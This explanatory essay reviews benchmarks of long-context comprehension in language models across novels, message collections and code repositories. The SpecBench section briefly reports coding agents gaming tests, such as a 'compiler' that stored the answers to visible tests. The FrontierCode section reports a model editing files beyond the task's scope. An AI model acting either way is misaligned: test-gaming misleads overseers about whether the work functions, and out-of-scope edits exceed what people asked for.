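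In the earlier experiments with maps learned from a prompt, Lepori and colleagues found that models whose activations matched a hidden grid of words often could not use the grid for a new task. By contrast, Mythos 5 can use a graph that fills its entire context window. But the GraphWalks prompt lists every link, whereas the models in the grid experiments had to infer the arrangement from a random walk.

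Even a perfect score could be explained by retrieval on demand. Each step of a search is a lookup by exact name, the easy kind of matching that NoLiMa removed. A model that reasons in writing can list the nodes at depth one, look up the links from each, and list the nodes at depth two. Its written reasoning then holds the state of the search, so its activations need to represent only the current step. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 with a very high reasoning setting, which allows this.

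No later line removes a link from the graph either, so the model never has to update anything, and updating is the second condition for an internal model. Each node has one unique name, whereas a novel may call the same character "Elizabeth", "Miss Bennet" and "she" on one page. All the links are explicit, so the task doesn't test whether the model infers what a text leaves unsaid.

A modified version could address some of these gaps by adding instructions to the list that cut or redirect earlier links, and by requiring the model to answer without writing intermediate steps. The model would then have to account for all the changes in a single pass through its layers. If it could do this for long chains of links and changes, it would be much more plausible that it keeps a running record, and researchers could look for that record by probing the tokens before the question.

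### Counting across nearly every line

Even a search through a large graph may depend on only some of the links, but other tests require nearly every line of the input. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds one from collections of short texts that are easy to classify one at a time. The input might be several thousand text messages, each with a date and a user number. The model must say whether a certain user sent more spam than ordinary messages, or whether spam became more common after a certain date. The messages are unlabeled, so the model has to classify them, select the relevant ones and add up the results.

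For questions with a numerical answer, a model earns partial credit of 0.75^|y − ŷ|, where y is the right number and ŷ is the model's. An answer that is off by two still earns 0.56 of a point. Even so, most models scored below 50 percent at 128,000 tokens. On the artificial collections, Gemini 3 Pro led by a clear margin on shorter inputs but dropped to about the level of Claude Sonnet by 256,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which was also tested, are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these scores are probably an outdated measure of what AI can do.

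The reasons models fail will stay relevant longer than their scores. Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the same inputs with the correct label printed next to every text, so the models only had to select and count. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger for long inputs. The models could evidently classify the texts but had trouble combining the results.

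Many of the lost points came from questions the models never answered. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit on reasoning and returned no answer on 45 percent of the artificial tasks. At 512,000 tokens, this happened on only 11.8 percent, and the researchers do not know why. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than random guessing, apparently because it tried to label every example in writing and ran out of room. A higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5 nano only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens.

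GPT-5.2 often described the task as impossible. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32 percent of the questions and got 52.8 percent of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 44.5 percent of those right. Over all questions, GPT-5.2 got about 17 percent right and GPT-5 about 37 percent. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, so strong retrieval does not guarantee a good result on aggregation, although much of the gap comes from questions GPT-5.2 did not attempt.

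We would expect the long written labelling if the models had kept no count while reading. Not keeping a count is hardly a defect in an internal model, though, because the question comes at the end and no reader could keep a tally for every question that might follow. People who had read 5,000 messages would also have to go back and count.

The second half of Oolong takes more natural text from transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which players improvise a Dungeons & Dragons story. Inputs range from one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to 24 episodes (1.3 million tokens). The questions cover, for example, how often characters cast spells or which kind of dice roll was most common. The answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. The players interrupt one another, return to earlier events and sometimes revise what happened, so a program cannot simply process the lines one by one.

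Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool and the ability to run code instead of the full transcript, with up to five steps per question. It scored about 16 points lower on one episode, and 18 lower on two, than when it had the full text in its window. This suggests that keyword search is a poor way to answer such questions, though five steps is a tight limit. The network could still retrieve information on demand internally, because attention heads can match on meaning and attend to thousands of positions at once.

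With one episode in its context window, GPT-5 scored about 59 percent, and adding an explanation of the game's spells and dice rolls raised the score by only 3.5 points. But the fans who compiled the statistics needed careful notes too. A viewer can follow the whole story without knowing how many spells the characters cast, so a low score doesn't show whether the model followed the plot.

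## Tests on whole novels

To follow a novel, a reader has to keep track of where characters are, what they know and what earlier events turn out to have meant. In *Think Before you Write*, Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller (2026) had models describe characters from whole books. They say this is hard because a character's relationships change as the story goes on, and the evidence is scattered and often only implied.

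*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Kristen Perrin's mystery *How to Solve Your Own Murder*. Emily Sparrow is pregnant when she disappears in 1966, and for most of the book either of two men could be the father. Her baby, Laura, grows up in an adoptive family and has a daughter, Annie. Late in the book, a man called John tells Annie that he is her grandfather, so he must be Laura's father. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the whole book as input but rejected the claim that the child was John's, because the father is never named explicitly. John and Annie's conversation takes place decades after Emily disappears, so a search for passages about her pregnancy could easily miss it.

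### Whole-book answers and chapter-by-chapter answers

In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from early 2025 on forty out-of-copyright novels, ten in each of four length groups. The models had to summarise the story in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

Writing correct answers for forty novels would have been expensive, so the researchers compared each model's answer for a whole novel with the combined answers it gave one chapter at a time. Chapters averaged 2,845 words. To combine the answers, the researchers joined the chapter summaries, kept the last location recorded for each character, and added up the time. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the whole-novel answer matches the combined one. The table gives results for three of the models,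 and its last column gives the score for random pairs of answers.

| Task and model | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 64,000 | 64,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Summary, DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Summary, Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 | – | 0.25 |
| Locations, GPT-4.1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
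| Locations, DeepSeek V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Locations, Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 | – | 0.00 |
| Time, GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Time, DeepSeek V3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Time, Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 | – | 0.22 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. The summaries support this only in part, because GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash summarised the longest novels about as consistently as the shortest. The location scores support it better. GPT-4.1 could find a hidden sentence anywhere in a million tokens, but its location score fell from 0.27 to 0.09 as the novels grew longer.

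No model scored above 0.25 on locations even for the shortest novels, and length doesn't explain those low scores. Models of about 70 billion parameters had almost always correctly located an object in Drożdż and Heilbron's stories of a few sentences, so the models tested on novels may have failed to track people over a longer plot. The scoring may also be responsible, because it depends partly on the overlap between the two answers, and a list built up chapter by chapter probably includes many minor characters that a model leaves out when it answers about the whole book.

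Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that the study's main weakness is its lack of human answers. A model that made the same mistake in both answers would get a high score, and a low score doesn't show which answer was wrong. For elapsed time, the whole-book answer may often be better, because adding up the time within chapters can miss the years that pass between them.

The researchers also turned off chain of thought for Qwen 3 to make the comparison with the other models fair. The results therefore probably understate what a model can do with a novel when it is allowed to reason in writing.

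In another variation, the researchers asked only about the first quarter, half or three quarters of each novel. Scores still fell as the novels got longer, and removing the rest of the text raised the scores. The unneeded text was evidently part of the difficulty, much as filler had been for Llama and Mistral on short problems.

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026) published the study at a workshop in March, with one more author. They add in the new abstract that the cost of annotating long texts had kept earlier tests on novels small, and they still report seven models and the same limit of 64,000 tokens. There seem to be no scores on this test for models released since early 2025.

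### True and false claims about new books

Karpinska and colleagues asked 23 people to write pairs of claims about novels they had read, one true and one false, that differed in a single respect. The resulting test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs on 67 books averaging about 98,600 words. A model reads the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

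The project's page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, gives an example from Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. Investigators find what seems to be a portal key in a character's wooden chest. The true claim is that an expert called Nusis cannot work out which kind of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the object is really the cure for a poison. Karpinska and colleagues report that one model's response to the true claim included a denial that the key had been in the chest, but its response to the false claim did not. Testing either claim alone would not have revealed this inconsistency.

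The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8 percent of pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 48.1 percent, and every open model scored below 25 percent. Human readers judged 97.4 percent of 152 claims correctly. That figure counts single claims rather than pairs, but even if the readers' four mistakes had all been in different pairs, they would have got about 95 percent of pairs right.

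For 121 of the pairs, annotators also noted how much of the book a reader needs to judge them. The six commercial models together got 59.8 percent right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6 percent when a longer passage was needed, and 41.6 percent when the evidence came from the whole book. Accuracy also varied by genre, from 56.4 percent for historical fiction to 46.8 percent for contemporary fiction and 38.8 percent for speculative fiction. Length alone doesn't explain this order, because the contemporary novels were the shortest on average. A model can use general knowledge to fill gaps in a realistic setting, but it has to get the rules of an invented world from the book.

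The models did not always reach right answers by following the story. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read. Among correctly judged claims, the share of explanations with errors ranged from 16.9 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 65.9 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Karpinska and colleagues also tested retrieval directly. For each claim, they gave GPT-4o only the 50 excerpts that best matched the claim's words, which made up 17 percent of the book on average. On the pairs that all the commercial models could attempt, GPT-4o scored 51.0 percent with the excerpts and 58.2 percent with the full text. Most of its success on this test therefore didn't require reading the whole novel.

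### Questions that combine several passages

*NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,000 questions about 83 novels, each depending on one to four paragraphs. GPT-4o first wrote a question about one paragraph. To make a harder version, it received another paragraph that shared a keyword with the first and rewrote the question to require both, repeating this step for three and four paragraphs. Human checkers agreed with the intended number of steps about 95 percent of the time. The tested models answered from continuous excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, usually shorter than the whole novel.

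The table gives the average accuracy of seven models, in percent.

| What the model received | One paragraph needed | Four paragraphs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant paragraphs | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Excerpt of 64,000 tokens | 86.4 | 73.8 |
| Excerpt of 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 68.9 |

The best result on the hardest questions was 78.8 percent, by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Gupta and colleagues see the results as a sign that multi-hop reasoning remains a core challenge. The first row suggests a narrower problem, because models could combine four paragraphs almost as easily as they could use one when the paragraphs were side by side. The researchers also removed every question that any model had missed in that setting, so the later errors must come mainly from having to find the paragraphs in a long text and use them at a distance.

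The questions may also need fewer paragraphs than intended. If a model had to find four paragraphs independently, each with the 81.7 percent success rate of the simplest questions, it would find all four about 45 percent of the time, below the actual 68.9 percent. The shared keywords may make the paragraphs easier to find together, or a model may be able to answer some questions without all four.

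### Plot holes

A question about a novel usually contains a clue to where the answer is, but a reader looking for plot holes has no such clue. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, the location of Watson's old war wound changes, and a reader notices only by comparing the two descriptions.

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define this kind of error formally. If F is the set of statements that hold in a story, a statement φ in F is a continuity error when

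F \ {φ} ⟹ ¬φ,

meaning that the rest of the story implies that φ is false. In practice, the reader often needs common sense as well to see the contradiction. The definition is close to the third condition for an internal model, that the encoded facts are consistent, except that here the text itself is inconsistent and the model has to notice.

To make such errors, the researchers split a story into three acts and had a model rewrite it as if one fact from the first act were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. People checked every result and accepted about 70 percent. The main test has 207 altered stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A harder version has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words. A model must decide whether a story has an error and, for a stricter score, point to the sentences that conflict. Because half of the main test's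 stories have no error, always answering "no error" scores 0.50 on both measures.

On the shorter stories, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 76 percent correctly, the same as nine undergraduates studying English, and scored 0.67 on the stricter measure, compared with their 0.68. On the longer stories, its accuracy fell to 56 percent and its stricter score to 0.35. The best model on the longer stories, o1, judged 61 percent correctly and had a stricter score of 0.53, while always answering "no error" would have scored 0.51. The researchers did not test people on the longer stories.

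These stories are far shorter than a novel and fit easily into any recent context window, so the failures can't be due to a lack of room. A more likely reason is the number of possible conflicts. A story of 150 sentences has more than 11,000 pairs of sentences, and, as with the vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger, the request doesn't indicate which pair conflicts. A reader who keeps an up-to-date situation model would notice the conflict on reaching the second statement, so poor results here are evidence against these models having reliably kept one.

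The models also reported errors that did not exist, for instance by miscounting the characters still alive or treating a character's bluff as a contradiction. People rarely made such mistakes and were more likely to overlook a detail. More reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made little difference to o1, and lowered o3-mini's stricter score. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no scores seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026.

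### Memory of famous books

Hamilton and colleagues checked whether models were answering from memory of their training data by giving them only a novel's title and author. Location scores fell to nearly zero, so the models' scores with the full novel came from the text. Summary scores fell by only about a third. The researchers call this limited evidence of memorisation, but the summaries still scored well above random pairs. Estimates of elapsed time were about as good without the novel as with it, so they are not evidence that the models used the text.

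They also shuffled the chapters. Shuffling should hardly affect a model that relied entirely on memory, but it lowered the scores for summaries and locations when the question covered only an early part of the book. It had no consistent effect on estimates of time.

NoCha avoids the problem by using new books. Of its 67 novels, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, too late to be in most of the training data of the first models tested. This protection weakens over time, because later models were probably trained on reviews and summaries of the same books. The project added 164 pairs on 13 more books in November 2024 and keeps most of its claims private. There seem to be no published NoCha scores for the leading models of late 2026.

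Gupta and colleagues used old, freely available novels that models could have memorized, so they checked for this by asking 800 of their questions without the text. Accuracy was low, which rules out memory as the main explanation for their results. *Finding Flawed Fictions* adds new plot holes to existing stories, but these are mostly old fairy tales, so a model that had memorized the original could detect the change without comparing the two halves of the altered story.

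In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the strictest filter. They had a model write questions about 103 novels, with help from plot summaries on Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart. They then removed every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book. This filter and checks for correctness and realism reduced the set from 11,584 questions to 1,124. Without the text, the best score on the remaining questions was 11.7 percent.

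### Scores from 2026

The newest results on whole novels are in *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026), which tested three models on four sets of questions. Three of the sets are NovelHopQA, SagaScale and *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,305 questions that students and other readers of English literature wrote about 89 novels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models received the book directly, up to the limit of their context windows.

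| Test | Qwen3-8B (40,000-token window) | GPT-5.5 (232,000) | GLM-5.3 (1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteraryQA | 44.8 | 51.0 | 76.6 |
| NovelHopQA | 20.4 | 54.0 | 75.8 |
| NovelQA | 29.8 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| SagaScale, English | 2.7 | 51.4 | 75.7 |

On NovelQA, the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62.3 percent when writing its own answers, and human readers scored 90 percent. GLM-5.3, a leading open model, therefore closed about a third of the gap between Claude and human readers, although a different model graded its answers than graded Claude's. Its NovelHopQA score is harder to compare with the 2025 results because GLM-5.3 received whole books and Zhang and colleagues used their own selection of 426 questions.

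GPT-5.5's scores are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested it on at most 100 questions per set, and its context window was too small for the longest books. On LiteraryQA it scored barely higher than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, which suggests that something other than reading ability lowered its score.

Qwen3-8B's scores show that a model can answer many questions in these tests without reading the whole book. Nine tenths of the books across the four sets are longer than 51,000 tokens, more than its window can hold, yet it answered 44.8 percent of the LiteraryQA questions correctly. It must have found many of the answers in the part it could see or remembered them from training. After the filter removed questions with memorised answers, it got only one of the 37 SagaScale questions right. SagaScale's books are also longer, so memory may explain only part of the difference.

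A language model can score well on these tests without an internal model of the whole story. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to search the books and read only what it needed, with at most 20,000 tokens in view at a time. It answered 67.8 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 74.3 percent for GLM-5.3 with the text in its window. Having the full text did help in SagaScale's experiments, where reading the whole book beat repeated searching by an average of 4.4 points when the book fitted into the model's window. Both results suggest that targeted lookups are enough for most of these questions.

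A model can rely less on lookup when it summarizes a novel, because it has to decide what matters. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and matched each summary sentence with the chapters it describes. The human summaries left out 22 percent of chapters, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and 24 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the models' averages include summaries they wrote from the title alone. By this measure, the best models cover a novel about as fully as people do.

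Most of the models gave more weight to the ending than people did, especially when they had the full text. When they had only the title, their summaries were spread more evenly but left out more chapters. Endings resolve a plot, so concentrating on them is not necessarily a failure of comprehension. But a model that integrated the whole story evenly would be less likely to favour the part closest to the end of its input.

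Hicke and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-9B's attention as it summarised four novels. For 63 percent of the summary sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the sentence described. The figure was 86 or 95 percent for the short novel *Carmilla*, depending on the prompt, but only 25 or 33 percent for *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters. For *Carmilla*, the model seems to have retrieved information from each chapter as it wrote about it, much as models look up facts in short texts. For *Rookwood*, it may have used information it had already gathered at later tokens, or its attention may have missed the right chapter. Attention weights alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show what information the model used from the tokens it attended to.

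## Tests on code repositories

A code repository is the set of files that make up a program. One file may call a function defined in a second, and that function may depend on a data format set in a third. These references are exact, and if the files are inconsistent, the program crashes or gives wrong results, whereas a novel can contain contradictions and still be readable. Researchers can check many answers by running the program instead of paying people to annotate the text.

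Most large tests on code use agents, which can complete some tasks without an internal model of the whole repository. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it open files, run commands and act many times in a row. Suppose a programmer changes a function so that it gives a customer's balance in cents rather than dollars. A language model with an internal model of the repository would already represent which other parts of the program use the balance. An agent without one can search for the function's name, correct each line it finds, run the program's tests and repair whatever fails, while representing only a few files at a time. This approach fails when something depends on the balance without mentioning the function, such as an invoice template that reads the balance from a saved file, and no test covers that dependency.

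### Program state in the activations

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied whether a network trained on code encodes what a program does at each step. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The programs used five instructions: step forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the training text gave five pairs of grids showing the robot's world before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of grids.

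Probes tested whether the robot's position, its direction and the presence of an obstacle in front of it could be read from the network while it wrote a program. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of correct programs rose together and were closely correlated (R² = 0.90 for the linear probe).

The activations might still have held only a list of the instructions so far, with the probe computing the robot's state from that list, as Liu's decoder did with stories. Jin and Rinard tested this by keeping the programs and activations but changing what the instructions meant. In one version, left and right swapped meanings. In another, every instruction got a new meaning, such as "turn right" moving the robot forward. They computed the states the programs would produce under the new rules and trained new probes to predict them from the same activations. If the activations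 held only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones. The table gives the average accuracy over the three features, in percent.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One additional layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two additional layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Accuracy fell in every comparison, which is evidence that the activations encode something about the robot's actual state, though it is less clear how much. When all the meanings change, four of the five instructions turn the robot, so accuracy may fall because its direction is harder to predict. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but accuracy then drops by only 1.7 to 5.9 points. A small drop would be expected even if the network encodes the robot's state, because a probe can easily compute a mirrored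 path from the original.

Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network encodes states it has not reached yet, which would be a sign of planning, but the evidence is thin. In predicting the state two steps ahead, the best probe was right 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.6 percent for assuming that the state does not change. One step ahead, the probe was less accurate than that assumption.

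The experiment changed the rules of the language and not the network's activations, so it does not show that the network uses the state it encodes. The programs also had at most ten instructions and no loops or conditionals. A repository, by contrast, can contain thousands of definitions that refer to one another. The large tests of coding agents measure whether the finished program works.

### Rebuilding a program without its source code

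*MirrorCode* measures how large a program an AI system can write on its own. The research group Epoch AI developed the test with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and launched it in June 2026. The system is given an existing program, its documentation and a set of example tests. It can run the program with any command and see the output, but it cannot read the code. It must then write a new program that produces exactly the same output, without internet access.

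The 25 target programs include small utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for cryptography and biology. Epoch AI runs hundreds or thousands of tests on each new program and counts it as solved only if it passes them all. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't succeed by storing the expected outputs in a table.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the one they failed was for a rarely used command for editing dates. On one of the largest tasks, a single run took 19 days and cost $2,600.

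According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at launch (56 percent), followed by GPT-5.5 (44 percent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (32 percent). Even failed attempts usually passed at least 90 percent of the tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the researchers' finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99 percent. The hardest programs were ruff, which checks and formats Python code, a mathematics package and a tool for authenticating email. All three models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

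Accounts differ on whether any model rebuilt the largest programs. The researchers Clark quotes say Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt Pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, while The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. Their thresholds for success may differ, since Epoch AI also describes gotree as solved despite the one failed test.

All the targets are open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. The agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on programs that did, so memorisation is probably not the main reason for their success.

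Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees MirrorCode as evidence that AI systems can orient themselves in an unfamiliar environment. It is weaker evidence that a model can hold a whole repository in its activations. The agent writes a new repository rather than reading an existing one, and it can reread and test any part of it. A toolkit with 40 commands also divides easily into small jobs, as long as the code shared by the commands is correct. When a run outgrows the context window, the scaffold shortens the history so that the agent can continue. Over 19 days, then, much of the agent's information about its program must have been in the files and the shortened history, not in activations from the first day.

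### The same model with less feedback

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same task. It gives agents 200 programs to rebuild, ranging from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. They include the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. Here too the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but all the grading tests are hidden. Opus 4.7 had very different results on the two benchmarks.

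| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Grading tests that the agent can run | About two thirds | None |
| Cost of a run by Opus 4.7 | $251 (gotree) | $3.81 (average) |
| Time limit | None in the original runs | 6 hours |
| Programs that Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt | 56 percent | None |

On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 passed at least 95 percent of the tests for only 3 percent of the programs. The programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode differ in difficulty, so the table is not a controlled comparison. The agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1 percent of ProgramBench runs, so lack of time does not explain their failures. They could have kept comparing their program with the original, but they had no failing tests to show them that it was unfinished. An agent with a full and accurate picture of both programs would have known what was still missing. The contrast suggests that much of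 the success on MirrorCode came from correcting errors that the tests exposed.

Anthropic's September system card reports ProgramBench scores of 87.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 85.4 percent for Claude Opus 5. These scores are the average share of hidden tests passed, not the share of programs that passed every test, so they cannot be compared with the 3 percent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also removed the time limit and excluded 34 programs whose original versions failed more than a tenth of the tests. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw, so many programs could still be unreliable even with an average of 87.6 percent.

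Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because some runs filled the whole million-token window. But its experiments with several agents show that the whole job doesn't have to fit in one window. In one experiment, a lead agent started and instructed helpers that never saw the original task description, and together they reached a higher final score than a single agent. The lead agent may still have had a good overall picture of the program, but the helpers evidently did useful work without one.

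Some of the best evidence for a representation inside the network comes from GPT-5.4's runs on ProgramBench, where it used a median of only 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all its code in a single edit. In 39.5 percent of runs, it never changed a file after creating it. Yet some of its programs passed at least three quarters of the tests. Because it rarely revised anything, most of these programs probably worked about as well when first written. To write such a program in one go, a model has to keep names, data formats and function calls consistent without error messages to guide it. It can look back at definitions it has already written, but when it calls a function it hasn't written yet, it has to anticipate what that function will do. The successful programs were small, however, with a median of nine functions.

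Remembering the original code could also help a model write a program in one go. Yang and colleagues tested for this by making the agents use a different programming language from the original. The two Claude Opus models' scores fell, but all three GPT models' scores rose by 4.2 points. GPT-5.4's results therefore seem unlikely to come from reciting the original code, although a model could remember a program's design and still write it in another language.

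### Parts that work separately but not together

If an agent models only one part of a program at a time, each part should work by itself, but errors should appear where the parts interact. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether features work alone and whether they work together. Agents built 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel whose reference version has 110,000 lines. The agents could see the tests that covered one feature at a time, but not the tests that combined those features as the specification said users would.

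The SQL database task is the clearest example. A database query can join two tables, group the rows and then filter the groups. The agents often wrote separate code for each operation. Each piece worked, but the pieces shared no record of which columns existed after a join. When a query joined an employees table with a departments table and grouped the result by a column from the departments table, the grouping code could not find that column. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

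Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, whatever the size of the program, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with size. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of runs had a larger gap, it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps. A few large gaps came from cheating, such as a "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, but failures to combine features were much more common.

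These failures support the local explanation, but they do not prove that the agents were unable to form a picture of the whole. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 to 9 points. The agent could build a shared design but did so only after the tests required one. On the C compiler task, the same change increased the gap by 25 points, because the agent struggled to meet many conflicting demands on closely connected code. The lack of such tests explains the SQL result, but the compiler result looks more like a real limit on how many interacting parts the agent could get right together.

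A much larger compiler shows that size alone does not always prevent a model from writing a working program. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, and the compiler's developers tested it on a standard collection of more than 900 C programs. In the SpecBench tests, it handled over 97 percent of the valid programs that combined several features. But it accepted programs that a C compiler should reject, including one that defines the same variable twice in the same place. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so no test had required the compiler to detect such errors. Anyone with a good understanding of C would know that these programs are wrong, but it is unclear whether the model lacked that knowledge or failed to apply it.

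Tests of a program's output also don't measure how its code is organised. Yang and colleagues compared ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75 percent of the tests with the human-written originals. The median solution had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the original. In a closer comparison of four models, the solutions had 10 to 29 percent as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer.

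A programmer would call this poor design, because people divide programs into small units so that they can understand and change one without thinking about the rest. But the design is not clear evidence that the model fails to represent the whole program. A model that can attend to an entire file at once has less need for such divisions, and nobody had asked the agents to write code for others to maintain. The design would cause problems later, when one feature has to be changed without breaking the others, and neither MirrorCode nor ProgramBench tests this.

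### Whether a change fits the project

FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition, gives an agent an existing repository and a description of something to fix or add, so it is closer to reading a long text than the rebuilding tests are. Version 1.1 has 150 tasks, written by maintainers of open-source projects and based on real changes to those projects. Hidden tests check whether the agent's change works, and other criteria cover its quality, such as whether it includes the necessary tests and avoids patterns that the maintainers prohibit. The aim is a change that maintainers could accept without editing.

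In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported results for version 2.0. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 45.5, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1. Fable 5.1 scored 32.4 percent, although it had passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests on ProgramBench. The two benchmarks use different scales, but passing most tests evidently does not guarantee that a model's changes suit a project.

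A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the repository. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 did best at medium reasoning effort. With more effort, its changes were more often correct, but its overall score fell because the test counts any edit outside the scope of the task as a failure, even a helpful one. Anthropic's examples include a comment added to a neighbouring file, an edit to a documentation page, and a new automated job when the model could have used one the project already had.

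To update a related documentation page, the model has to link the page to the code, which is a sign that it represents more than the lines it was asked to change. The unnecessary job, by contrast, suggests that the model did not represent what the project already contained, or did not use that representation. FrontierCode penalises both errors, so its total score does not show which one occurred.

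On another coding test, DeepSWE, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes failed hidden tests because its code followed the repository's conventions. The tests accepted only one particular solution, although others were equally valid. Following the conventions suggests that the model takes the surrounding project into account, but it could have learned them from two or three nearby files. To know that no existing job in a project already does the work, an agent must have a picture of the whole project or think to search for such a job.

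## What chain of thought and written notes add

Coding agents that work for days keep much of what they record about a program in files, and reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer a question about a text. Both can reach answers that the same network would miss if it had to reply immediately. Writing helps because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes input for later ones.

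### The limit on a single pass

A transformer runs through its stack of layers once to produce each token. Each layer works on all positions in parallel, so a step that needs the result of another step must happen in a later layer. An 80-layer model therefore has the same number of consecutive steps available for a 100-word story as for a novel.

Whether that is enough depends on the task. Suppose five balls, A to E, are in positions 1 to 5, and a text describes three swaps.

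| Instruction | Places 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the balls in places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap the balls in places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap the balls in places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Ball A goes from place 1 to place 3 and then to place 5. No instruction names ball A, and the second swap moves it only because the first put it in place 3. If the first two swaps came in the opposite order, ball A would end in place 3. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, point out that many ordinary problems contain this tracking problem, such as a story in which people trade coins, a program that swaps the values of variables, and a chess game recorded only by the start and end squares of each move.

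A text about someone flipping a light switch is easier. The switch's final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so the order doesn't matter and a network can count all the flips in parallel.

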